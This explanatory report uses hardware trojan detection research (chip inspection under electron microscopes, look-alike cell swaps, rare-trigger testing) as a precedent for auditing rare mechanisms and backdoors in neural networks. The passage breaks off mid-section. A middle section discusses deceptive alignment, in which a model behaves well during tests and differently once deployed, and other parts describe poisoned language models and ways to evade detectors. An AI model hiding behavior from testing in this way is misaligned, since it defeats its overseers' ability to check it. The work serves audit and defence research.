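# Hardware trojans and malicious code as precedents for auditing rare mechanisms in neural networks

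## Hidden components, rare triggers and what an audit can miss

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, usually made during design or manufacture. Its trigger is the input or condition that activates it, and its payload is what the circuit then does, such as leaking a key or corrupting a result. Programs and neural networks can contain similar hidden functions. In any of these systems, a hidden function that acts only under a particular condition is called a backdoor.

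People who inspect chips and software have searched for backdoors for years, and some have measured how many they find. Their experience bears on how likely an audit would be to find a dangerous mechanism that is small and rarely active in a large neural network. An audit here is a deliberate search of a system for components or behavior that should not be there, and its coverage is the share of the system, or of its possible inputs, that the auditors have examined.

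A rare mechanism is computation inside a trained network that affects its behavior on only a small share of inputs. The term includes planted backdoors, but a rare mechanism can be dangerous even if nobody planted it. Most are presumably harmless. A translation network, for example, needs some computation for unusual words, which is also inactive most of the time, so inactivity alone is poor evidence of malice.

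The trigger and payload of a hardware trojan can both be tiny. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (Pan and Mishra, 2022) describes a trojan with a trigger of three logic gates and a payload of one, which flips an output bit when the trigger fires. According to *TrojanLoC* (2025), attackers often put both parts into small modules where signals seldom change, because simulation and testing cover those modules less well.

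### What chips, programs and networks consist of

A chip consists of logic gates, each of which computes something simple, such as whether two signals are both on. Engineers first describe the chip's behavior in a text that resembles a program. Software turns that text into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, the drawing that the factory reproduces in silicon. An attacker can tamper with the chip at any of these stages. But each stage also leaves a record, and an unaltered record can serve as a golden model, the chip engineers' term for a trusted version that an inspector compares with the finished chip.

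People write programs as source code, which others can read and a compiler translates into machine instructions. If a program deletes files on a certain date, its source code normally contains a line that checks the date. A reviewer can look for that line, though they may overlook it or the author may have disguised it.

A neural network has no such statement. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, give the standard description. Neurons stand in layers, and a number called a weight expresses the strength of each connection between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the first neuron of the next layer computes

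h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂).

Training sets the weights. A procedure measures the network's error E on a batch of examples, works out how the error would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step α in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

w ← w − α∇E(w).

Training adjusts a network's weights repeatedly until they settle. People choose the examples, the error measure and the layout of the layers, but nobody chooses what any particular weight is for. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The network may still contain a condition such as "if the date is after March", spread over thousands of weights that are also used in other computations.

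AI models have recently begun to read weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra a small network that plays the video game Breakout and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, Astra had written that network itself, weight by weight, and had left all but 815 of its 20,486 weights at zero, so the network was in effect already a program. Ordinary training produces a network that uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. On networks trained on three new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

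The same team had Astra audit networks by reading their weights as plain text, without running any code. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training. It picked out one that they had poisoned by extra training afterward in 7 of 10 runs, and a malicious add-on set of weights in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behavior. Reading weights can therefore sometimes flag a suspicious network, which is useful for screening but much less useful for deciding how dangerous the network is.

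Reading a network's weights gets harder as the network grows, and large language models have billions of weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model got local arithmetic right, inferring for instance that one network had gone through only about three training steps, but it mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognizes animals. Ahmed found no sign that the model traced the computation through the middle layers.

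Reading the weights in advance is a form of static detection, which examines a system before use. Dynamic detection instead checks each input as the system runs. Running the network can reveal things that its weights do not. Ahmed recounts that Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or prone to flattery, but could once it had access to the models' attention patterns, which show the words a model draws on as it processes a text.

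### An early comparison of the two kinds of trojan

Pan and Mishra compare hardware trojans with AI trojans, their term for backdoors in machine-learning models. Both consist of a rare trigger and a small payload, and neither disturbs normal operation until the attacker supplies the right input. A rogue employee or an outside supplier can insert either kind, since companies outsource the training of models much as they outsource the manufacture of chips. The one major difference they identify is in the payload. An AI trojan mainly makes a model give a wrong answer, while a hardware trojan can also leak information or shut the system down.

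They then combined the two subjects by planting a backdoor in a neural network that checks circuits for hardware trojans and was 98.5% accurate on normal samples. They trained a second network on three circuit features that the first one ignores, and merged the two. The second network outputs zero, which leaves the verdict unchanged, unless those features match a signature chosen by the attacker, in which case it reverses the verdict. An attacker triggers the backdoor by altering fewer than 25 gates in a circuit without changing what the circuit does. The attack reached a 100% success rate on circuits from a public benchmark collection, but with the simplest version of the second network, the rate still swung by about ten percentage points after first reaching 100%.

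The comparison is useful but limited. The one difference it gives is now out of date, because language models produce open-ended text and a payload can do almost anything that text can do. It also leaves out two differences that matter more to an auditor, both of which Liu and colleagues had pointed out five years earlier. The buyer of a trained network has no equivalent of a golden chip to compare it with, so the buyer can only test it. Users also accept that a network makes occasional mistakes, so a wrong output is weak evidence of tampering, whereas a digital circuit that adds two numbers wrongly has a fault of some kind.

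### Three origins of a rare mechanism

Both of these papers assume an attacker. Liu and colleagues imagine a company that buys a face-recognition network to control a door. The vendor has trained the network to admit a spy. The company tests it on the faces of its own staff, and it passes because the vendor planned ahead and chose a trigger that lies outside the test data. Pan and Mishra's *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, a longer version of the Florida work, describes two ways to plant a trojan. The attacker can slip mislabeled examples into the training data, or build a separate detector for the trigger and merge it into the finished network.

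A rare mechanism can also arise by accident. Networks pick up shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grass, and a shortcut can work like a trigger. Researchers call this a natural trojan. It ought to be easier to find because no one is keeping it secret, but no one knows what it is either. Natural trojans also make it harder to define what an audit should look for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, acknowledges that when a network keeps misclassifying one category, it can be hard to tell a trojan from bad training.

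The remaining possibility is a model that behaves well while people test it and differently afterward, which researchers call deceptive alignment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, treats it as a special kind of backdoor. The trigger is any clue that the system has left its training environment. The system detects the clue through its own reasoning, and ordinary training produces the backdoor without a saboteur. In a talk of the same title, Hilton (2024) explains that training might leave such a backdoor in place because methods such as learning from human feedback improve a model's average behavior on the inputs it sees but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

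The likelihood of deceptive alignment is still disputed, but one ability it depends on has already appeared in models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that can tell the difference may not exploit it, but the ability weakens any argument that a model will behave well in use because it behaved well in tests.

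### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose that a random test input activates the trigger with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 9.5% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and three million have about a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p tests. Conversely, three million tests without an incident support only the claim that p is below about one in a million. A trigger that rare could still occur a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion daily requests.

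Attackers can make p far lower. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the standard example of a trigger that responds to one of 2ᵏ input combinations, where k is the number of input bits. At 32 bits, a 95% chance of activating the trigger takes about 13 billion random tests. At 64 bits it takes about 55 billion billion, which would take about 1,750 years at a billion tests a second.

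Because p depends on the test inputs as well as on the trigger, a trigger that is rare in use can be common in testing. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives an example of a rare trigger that fires when the eight bits of a data byte read the same backward and forward. Sixteen of the 256 possible bytes have that property, so fifty random bytes have about a 96% chance of including at least one. A tester might still notice nothing, since the payload stops a counter from resetting and the damage builds up over several transmissions. The formula gives the chance of setting off a payload, but a tester must also recognize it, which is harder in a network whose users already expect some errors.

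The formula may not help with a deceptively aligned model. If the trigger is the absence of testing and the model recognizes every test, p is zero during the audit, and running more tests does not raise the chance of detection.

### How many alarms are real

Auditors who do raise an alarm face a different calculation. Three quantities enter it. The detection rate d is the share of hidden components present that the audit finds. A false positive is a harmless component that the audit flags as suspicious, and the false positive rate f is the share of harmless components that it flags. The base rate b is how common hidden components are among the systems or parts that the auditors examine. The share of alarms that are real is

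d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 networks, 10 contain a backdoor, and the auditor's tools have a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The audit catches 9 of the 10 backdoored networks and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only 9 of 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If half of the networks had backdoors, the same tools would raise 4,500 true alarms and 50 false ones, and about 99% of the alarms would be real.

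Researchers often test detectors on sets of networks where trojans are common. Reese and colleagues' program built 19,264 networks, about half of which contained a trojan, and false positives were a major problem even at that rate. Nobody knows what share of networks in actual use contain trojans, but it is surely far below half.

The formula also applies to dynamic detection, where auditors examine inputs instead of networks. The best filter that Liu and colleagues tried caught 99.8% of trigger inputs and wrongly flagged 12.2% of legitimate ones. If one input in 10,000 were a trigger, about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. Such a filter suits only the few systems that can tolerate refusing an eighth of their legitimate inputs.

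Auditors cannot estimate the detection rate d from real cases alone, because the backdoors an audit misses go unrecorded. Researchers therefore plant defects themselves, have auditors search without knowing where the defects are, and count how many the auditors find. The resulting rate holds for defects that resemble the planted ones.

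## Comparing finished chips with their blueprints under an electron microscope

An inspector with a trusted blueprint can check every part of a chip against it without setting off a trojan's trigger, so it does not matter how rarely the trigger fires. The inspector needs clear pictures of the parts and a way to recognize one that does not belong. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in May 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how often this works on four full-sized chips. The team came mainly from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office.

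### Forty alterations among 3.4 million cells

Engineers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each compute one function. The factory supplies a library of a few hundred types. Filler cells occupy the gaps between the working cells and compute nothing. The four chips came from the successive 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer (nm, billionths of a meter) generations of manufacturing. The industry names each generation after the smallest structure that a factory can reliably produce. The team inspected areas containing 3,410,580 cells in total. The 28 nm chip had about three times as many cells as the 90 nm chip, in less than half the area.

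Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. This substitution works because the comparison shows a mismatch whether the chip or the file was altered. A separate blue team then searched for differences between the chips and the files, without knowing where to look or exactly what to look for. Using separate teams was meant to reduce bias.

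The red team altered ten cells per chip, at random positions. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the description of the published data by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, lists four altered filler cells and six altered working cells per chip. (One of the team's slides reverses the two numbers, but the results table on a later slide matches the data.) At the four filler positions, the blue team found a working cell on the chip where the file listed an empty one, as if an attacker had added logic in a gap. At the other six, the chip and the file had different working cells of the same size, as if an attacker had swapped one for another. In total, the red team altered 40 of 3.4 million cells, or about one in 85,000.

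### From a chip to a list of suspects

The cells lie in the lowest layer of a chip, under a stack of metal wiring, so the blue team reached them from the back. It milled away some of the silicon, etched away more with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and can resolve much finer detail than a light microscope. Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 overlapping photographs.

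Software stitched the photographs together and lined them up with the design file. Pictures taken from behind are mirror images, so the team had to flip and rotate the coordinates. Small stitching errors had also turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, which shifting and scaling could not fix, so the team applied a perspective transformation. The program could then cut out the picture of each cell and attach the design file's label for that position.

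The program used a different check for each kind of alteration. Working cells have vias, vertical metal contacts that show up as bright spots, so vias where the file listed filler suggested added logic. The program checked working cells by template matching, taking one picture of each cell type as a template and comparing every other cell with the same label against it. Some types look too similar for whole pictures to separate them well, so for those the program reduced the template to a mask of its vias and compared the masks.

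The blueprint thus showed only which cell belonged where. The chip itself showed what each type of cell should look like, because it repeats the same types many times. A neural network has no standard parts to compare with one another, though an earlier version of the same network can sometimes serve as a partial reference.

### What the blue team found

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations. The three it missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip.

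| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells inspected | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False positives | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 | 517 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 7% | 63% | 40% | 2% | 7% |

Only about one untouched cell in 6,600 raised a false alarm. But altered cells were much rarer than false alarms, so only 37 of the 554 alarms, or about 7%, were real. The university's announcement gives about 500 false positives among more than 1.5 million standard cells, a total that presumably leaves out the filler. By that count the false positive rate is roughly twice as high, at about one in 3,000.

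About 8% of alarms were real in the hypothetical audit of 10,000 networks described earlier, a share similar to that in the chip inspection. But the chip inspectors were much better off, because each alarm pointed to a single cell and the blueprint listed what should be there. An analyst had to look at 554 pictures instead of 3.4 million, which would take about nine hours at a minute each. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false positives, and an analyst can often recognize dirt in the picture. An alarm about a whole network doesn't show where the suspicious part is or what should be there instead.

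At 28 nm the program found only three of the six swapped cells, a sample so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Puschner and colleagues thought image quality was part of the problem. The pictures were noisy, and a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on a chip that small. They suggested using better microscopes and algorithms that can handle poor images, and hoped other groups would use the published pictures to improve on the results.

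### Cells that look alike and do different things

A second team, which included Moos and two other members of the original team, took up the offer. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the failures at 28 nm came from the pictures or from the cells. A better microscope helps an inspector if the pictures are poor, but not if two cells that do different things have the same visible structure.

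The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. At 28 nm a simple brightness threshold was no longer enough to find them, so the team treated the image as a flooded landscape in which brighter points are higher. As the water level falls, islands emerge and later merge. A real via stays a separate island for a long time, while islands caused by noise soon merge into others.

For each type of cell the team then sampled 50 copies, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority of them. This removed most of the dirt and noise that affects any single picture. A person checked each of the resulting models, and fewer than 10% needed correcting. To compare two types, the researchers slid one model over the other until as many vias as possible coincided, and computed

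similarity = matched via positions / (matched via positions + unmatched vias).

A score of 1 means that every via coincides, and 0 means that none does. For two versions of an OR gate, 12 vias matched and 4 did not, which gives 12/16 = 0.75. The team scored only pairs of cells with the same width, because a cell of a different width would not fit in the gap. They also required the two cells to have different functions, because swapping cells that do the same thing would not help an attacker.

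Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28 nm library had a similarity score of exactly 1. Four of them paired a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, with an inverter, which flips it. The fifth paired an XOR gate, which is on when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which is on when they are the same. Almost all of the most similar pairs at 28 nm and 90 nm were opposites of this kind. An attacker who swaps a gate for its opposite reverses a signal without moving any wires.

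The researchers next estimated how often an inspector would miss such a swap. For each of the ten most similar pairs of cells in each library, they compared every copy of one cell on the chip with the model of the other, as if the blueprint had listed the wrong type. The miss rate is the share of copies that passed as genuine.

| Chip | Average similarity | Pairs scoring 1 | Miss rate of the new method on the ten most similar pairs |
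|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | Cannot separate the top pair; close to zero for the other nine |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | About 20% or less for eight pairs; about 50% for two |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Cannot separate the top pair; lower for most others |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Very high for the top five pairs; much lower for the rest |

The older methods did worse on most of these pairs. At 90 nm, template matching missed almost every swap among the ten pairs, and at 28 nm the via masks failed on all ten. When two cell types score the same, no threshold can separate them. The program must either pass all such cells and miss every swap, or flag them all and leave the decision to a person looking at the same picture. The researchers doubt that a skilled analyst would do better.

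Better imaging would therefore solve only part of the problem. Average similarity was still higher at 28 nm after the team had averaged out most of the noise, which suggests that the cells themselves have become more alike. The team expects this to get worse in chips with even smaller features. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm. The paper also cites an analysis of a 55 nm library that found no identical patterns, though many similar ones.

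### Why random alterations flattered the inspectors

Dorschel and colleagues also ran their method on the original forty-alteration experiment, where it found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It improved on the earlier program partly because it flags a cell only if some other type fits it better, whereas the earlier program flagged cells that fitted their listed type poorly. Dust makes a cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm under the new rule.

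False positives among the swapped cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the program mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together, since they tend to fail on different images.

On the same images, the same method found every swap the red team made at random and almost none of the swaps a knowledgeable attacker would choose. Look-alike cells are uncommon. The nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm account for 9,631 cells on that chip, about 0.7% of the total including filler. A random swap would rarely land on one of them, and would then also have to replace it with its exact double. Six random swaps will therefore almost always include no such case, but an attacker can search the cell library for one.

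A better program found the three original misses in the same pictures, so the pictures were good enough to reveal them. The misses had drawn attention to image quality, but the more serious weakness was that the experiment had never tried some swaps. The 92.5% detection rate describes alterations like those the red team planted, and a deliberate attacker has every reason to make different ones. Planting more alterations at random would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty without correcting this bias.

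The choice of alteration matters even more for a whole trojan than for a single cell, because finding any part of a trojan exposes it. If a trojan needs m swapped cells and the inspector misses each independently with probability q, the whole trojan goes undetected with probability qᵐ. With three cells and a 50% miss rate, that probability is 12.5%. If the swapped cells look identical to the originals, q is close to 1, and the attacker can use several with almost no extra risk of detection.

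### A processor backdoor made of two swaps

To test whether such swaps could do real damage, Dorschel and colleagues designed versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor, with the 65 nm and 28 nm libraries. A processor keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory by checking, before each sensitive operation, whether the program has sufficient privilege. The team made the logical formula for this check always true by replacing three XNOR gates with XOR gates in the 65 nm version and two inverters with buffers in the 28 nm version. Any program could then read encryption keys or bypass the computer's startup checks. The researchers verified the designs in simulation but did not manufacture them or carry out the attacks.

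Both versions leave the wiring unchanged, but they are probably not equally hard to find. No two cells in the 65 nm library were identical, and the new method missed at most about half of the swaps in any of the ten most similar pairs. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all three swaps would be at most about one in eight. The inspector might still have to check thousands of false alarms to find the real swaps. At 28 nm, the two swaps would almost certainly go undetected.

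Neither backdoor has a trigger, so the check fails all the time, and the researchers concede that the first program to attempt a forbidden access would expose it. Hiding the backdoor from such a test would require a trigger, which would need significantly more altered cells and a more sophisticated design. An attacker who can only swap cells for their opposites also has few parts for building one. The experiment shows that a harmful change can escape detection under a microscope, but not that such a change can also escape ordinary testing.

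The remedy is to tell the design software, before laying out a chip, not to use any cell that has a look-alike. For the 28 nm library this meant prohibiting 72 cells, nine types in eight variants each, and the software built the same logic from other parts. The processor grew by only 0.013%, slowed by 0.047% and used 0.022% more power. The prohibited cells remain in the factory's library, so an attacker could still insert one, but it would have to replace a cell that looks different. The researchers also urge factories to design libraries in which no two types share a via pattern.

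Engineers can therefore make a chip easier to inspect before it is manufactured. They give up a negligible amount of performance, and an attacker then has to make changes that are visible under a microscope. Each library needs to be analyzed only once, and the analysis could use the library's detailed drawings instead of microscope pictures.

### Changes that leave the picture intact

An attacker with more control over the factory can change the doping of existing transistors instead of using look-alike cells. Doping adds traces of other elements to silicon, and the choice of element determines whether a region conducts mainly through negative or positive charges. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed trojans that change only this doping. An inverter, for instance, has one transistor that connects its output to the power supply and another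 that connects it to ground. With the wrong doping in both, the output is permanently connected to power and never to ground, so it stays on whatever the input. The metal wiring and the other visible layers do not change.

The researchers applied the idea to a random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a hidden value c with a hidden key K, using a standard cipher, AES:

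r = AES_K(c).

The trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows, which leaves only 2ⁿ possible outputs instead of 2¹²⁸. With n = 32, an attacker would have about 4.3 billion numbers to try, which a computer can do quickly. The output still looks random because the cipher scrambles the few bits that vary. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, and ordinary optical inspection would not reveal the change.

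A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the doping is visible after all. An electron microscope knocks electrons out of the surface it scans, leaving it positively charged. Contacts connected to a large conducting region quickly draw replacement electrons, lose their charge and look bright, while those connected to a small region stay charged and look dark. The doping determines which regions connect, so differences in brightness reveal the doping. The team distinguished all four combinations of doping on a 180 nm test chip.

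Sugawara and colleagues found that telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification, and so up to sixteen times as many pictures. They estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates takes 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it would take up to 1,232 at the higher one. Dorschel and colleagues expect this kind of imaging to be extremely expensive across a whole modern chip, and left it out of their study. When they report that two cells are indistinguishable, they therefore mean in ordinary pictures, and doping-sensitive imaging might separate some of the pairs.

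Companies already use altered doping to stop competitors from copying their circuits, so they want the alterations to be hard to see. This conflicts with the need to inspect chips for trojans. Sugawara and colleagues left open whether a chip can be both hard to copy and easy to inspect.

### What a match with the blueprint establishes

Imaging a chip in this way destroys it, so an inspector has to assume that the chips people will use match the one imaged. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker altered the design files or the factory's masks, the stencils that print the pattern, because every chip made from them carries the change. It is much weaker if someone swapped a few chips in transit. If 1% of a batch were altered, an inspector would need to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Even at 23 hours per chip, imaging them would take more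 than nine months of microscope time.

Methods that leave the chip intact are less sensitive. X-ray imaging fine enough to see cells has so far needed a particle accelerator, and infrared light shows less detail. Inspectors can also compare a chip's power consumption with that of a golden chip, but Becker and colleagues report that this typically misses trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. Two of the 1.47 million cells on the 28 nm chip are about one in 730,000, well below that range.

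A perfect match also doesn't show that the blueprint is free of trojans. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) assume that the original layout is benign and that the danger lies in manufacturing and transport. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption, which excludes dishonest employees at the design company, tampered design software, and circuit blocks bought from other companies. If a trojan entered through any of those, the factory would reproduce it and the chip would still match its blueprint under the microscope. An inspector who distrusts the design has to examine the design files or test what the chip does, and a test reveals a trojan only if it sets off the trigger.

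## Testing chips for triggers that almost never fire

Testing a chip leaves it intact, so a company can check every chip it receives instead of destroying a few and trusting the rest. The tester feeds in input patterns, which are sets of on and off values for the chip's inputs. In logic testing, the tester compares the chip's outputs with those the design should produce. In side-channel analysis, the tester measures a physical quantity, usually power consumption, and looks for a deviation from a golden chip.

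Logic testing needs no golden chip, because engineers can find the correct outputs by simulating the design. But it reveals a trojan only if a test pattern sets off the trigger and the payload's effect reaches an output. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra's *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis* gives both conditions as reasons to measure side channels, such as power draw. A trojan can draw extra power even when only part of its trigger is active.

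### How rare signals combine

An attacker can build a very rare trigger from signals that are only fairly rare. Suppose four independent signals inside a chip are each on for 10% of inputs. All four are then on together for 0.1⁴ of inputs, or one in 10,000, and a tester needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen. Large chips contain much rarer signals. Four independent signals that are each on for one input in 10,000 would all be on together for one in 10¹⁶, and a tester running a billion random inputs a second would need nearly a year for the same 95% chance.

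The exact 32-bit match described earlier falls between these cases, and a million random patterns have about a 0.02% chance of including it. (Triggers in language models are often less exact, which makes them easier to hit.)

Testers cannot try every combination of signals. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimated that a circuit with only 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Each trigger could be paired with a payload in many places, which brings the estimate to about 100 billion possible trojans.

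### Choosing patterns that excite rare signals

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore focused on individual signals. If a set of test patterns switches every rare signal to its rare value many times, it will probably also produce the combination that an attacker chose.

Their program starts with random input patterns and simulates the circuit to count how many rare signals each pattern sets to their rare values. It takes the patterns with the highest counts first, flips their bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the count. It stops once every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times. They mostly used N = 1,000.

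The benefit depends on the number of signals in the trigger. If p₁ is the probability of the rarest signal, exciting it N times takes about N/p₁ random patterns. A trigger made of q independent signals fires with probability p₁p₂…p_q on each pattern, so the expected number of times it fires is

S = (N/p₁) · p₁p₂…p_q = N · p₂p₃…p_q.

With N = 1,000 and four signals at 10%, S is 1, so the trigger has about a 63% chance of firing at least once. With six such signals, S is 0.01. An attacker can add a signal with very little effort, and each one makes the tester's job ten times harder.

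The team tested the method on eight small benchmark circuits by simulating up to 100,000 randomly chosen trojans in each. With four-signal triggers, the test patterns set off 93.5% of the trojans, but only 82.8% produced an error that reached an output. Standard factory tests, which are designed to find manufacturing defects rather than working circuitry that someone has added, set off only 19.7%, and 13.4% produced an error that reached an output.

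Random testing was a stronger baseline. A set of 100,000 random patterns triggered 88.7% of the trojans and exposed 72.3%, although it was about seven times as long as the program's average set. Random patterns did so well partly because the triggers were fairly easy to set off. The team counted a signal as rare if it took its rare value up to 20% of the time, and four independent signals at that limit would all take their rare values once in 625 inputs on average.

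Later methods looked for better patterns, and *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists the rates that each method's developers reported. GA+SAT (2015) combined a search modeled on evolution with a program that solves logical equations, and reached 79.4%. TARMAC (2021) looked for groups of rare signals that can all occur together, then for an input that produces each group, and reached 93.1%. TGRL (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and reached 96.1%.

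For logic tests, these figures give the share of trojans whose trigger fired. As the 2009 results show, a tester would notice somewhat fewer.

### Measuring power instead

A chip uses power mainly when its signals switch on or off, so researchers often use the amount of switching as a stand-in for power. They compare the trojan's effect with the chip's normal activity:

sensitivity = |switching with trojan − switching without| / switching without.

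They take the largest value over all pairs of consecutive patterns. A trojan commonly counts as detected if this value exceeds 10%, since smaller differences get lost in noise and ordinary variation between chips. The best patterns therefore cause a lot of switching where a trojan might be and little elsewhere. MaxSense (2021), which searches for such patterns, reported a rate of 96.6%.

The comparison requires a chip without the trojan. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that a company that distrusts its factory has no reliable way to get one. Researchers who calculate the sensitivity in simulation have a perfect reference copy and no measurement noise.

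### Trojans chosen by an optimizer

Researchers had tested all of these methods on trojans whose trigger signals they picked at random from the rare ones. Gohil and colleagues chose the signals deliberately. They assumed an attacker at the factory who has the full layout and knows what kind of test the customer will use, but not the exact patterns. They trained a reinforcement-learning program to pick four signals one at a time, rewarding it if all four could occur together but tests were unlikely to make them do so.

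The team tested 100 random and 100 optimized trojans in each of eight circuits, which ranged from 1,801 to 193,141 gates. The table gives average detection rates.

| Method | Rate its developers reported | Random trojans | Optimized trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERO | 93.5% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| GA+SAT | 79.4% | 48.5% | 12.0% |
| TGRL (four circuits only) | 96.1% | 41.0% | 22.5% |
| TARMAC | 93.1% | 85.6% | 24.8% |
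| All logic tests together | none | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| MaxSense (power) | 96.6% | 54.6% | 16.8% |

Most methods did much worse than their developers had reported even on random trojans, so the optimizer explains only part of the decline. Gohil and colleagues had to rewrite most of the methods themselves, and they used larger circuits and rarer signals. They also gave the logic tests the same number of patterns as TGRL. For two of TGRL's four circuits, the patterns its developers supplied did not fit the version of the circuit under test. On the other two, TGRL detected 79% of random trojans and 44% of optimized ones.

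The comparison between random and optimized trojans is cleaner, because the same tests ran on the same circuits. TARMAC did best against random trojans, missing an average of 14.4%, but it missed an average of 75.3% of optimized ones, about five times the share. The paper's headline figure, that optimized trojans were 47 times as successful against TARMAC, is less informative because it averages the ratios for the eight circuits. A rise in evasion from 1% to 87% on one circuit counts as an 87-fold increase in that average.

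On three of the four largest circuits, MaxSense missed at least 99% of even the random trojans, because four extra signals barely change the activity of a large chip. An attacker would not need an optimizer to evade detection on those circuits.

Trojans chosen to evade one known set of tests usually failed to evade another. The team also chose trojans at random from those that a commercial testing program's patterns failed to set off. Only 13% of them escaped TARMAC, about the same as for purely random trojans. The optimizer did better because it searched for signal combinations that are unlikely to occur under any patterns. On the three largest circuits, all of its trojans with more than four trigger signals escaped TARMAC.

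To show that such triggers could do damage, the team attached two of them to payloads in the design of mor1kx, an open-source processor. One payload gave an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system, and the other froze the processor until someone restarted it. The team verified the attacks in simulation and did not manufacture the chip.

The optimizer worked poorly on one circuit, a multiplier of 2,416 gates, where all the logic tests together still caught 90% of the optimized trojans. Many of the multiplier's rare signals tend to occur together, so tests that excite one often excite several. Gohil and colleagues suggest designing other circuits with the same property. Like a ban on look-alike cells, this would make a chip easier to check before manufacture.

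### Processors that come without a blueprint

MERO and its successors choose test patterns by simulating the chip's netlist. A company that buys an off-the-shelf processor has no netlist, but it has a manual listing the instructions the processor executes. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for the missing design by using a related public one.

They started from the same open-source processor, mor1kx, and ran ordinary programs on it in simulation to find rare internal events, such as a misaligned memory access. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, described each event and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed to compile, ran forever or did not cause the event, the system passed the failure back to the model, which tried again. The team then ran the finished programs on two other processors, which stood in for products whose design the buyer cannot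 see.

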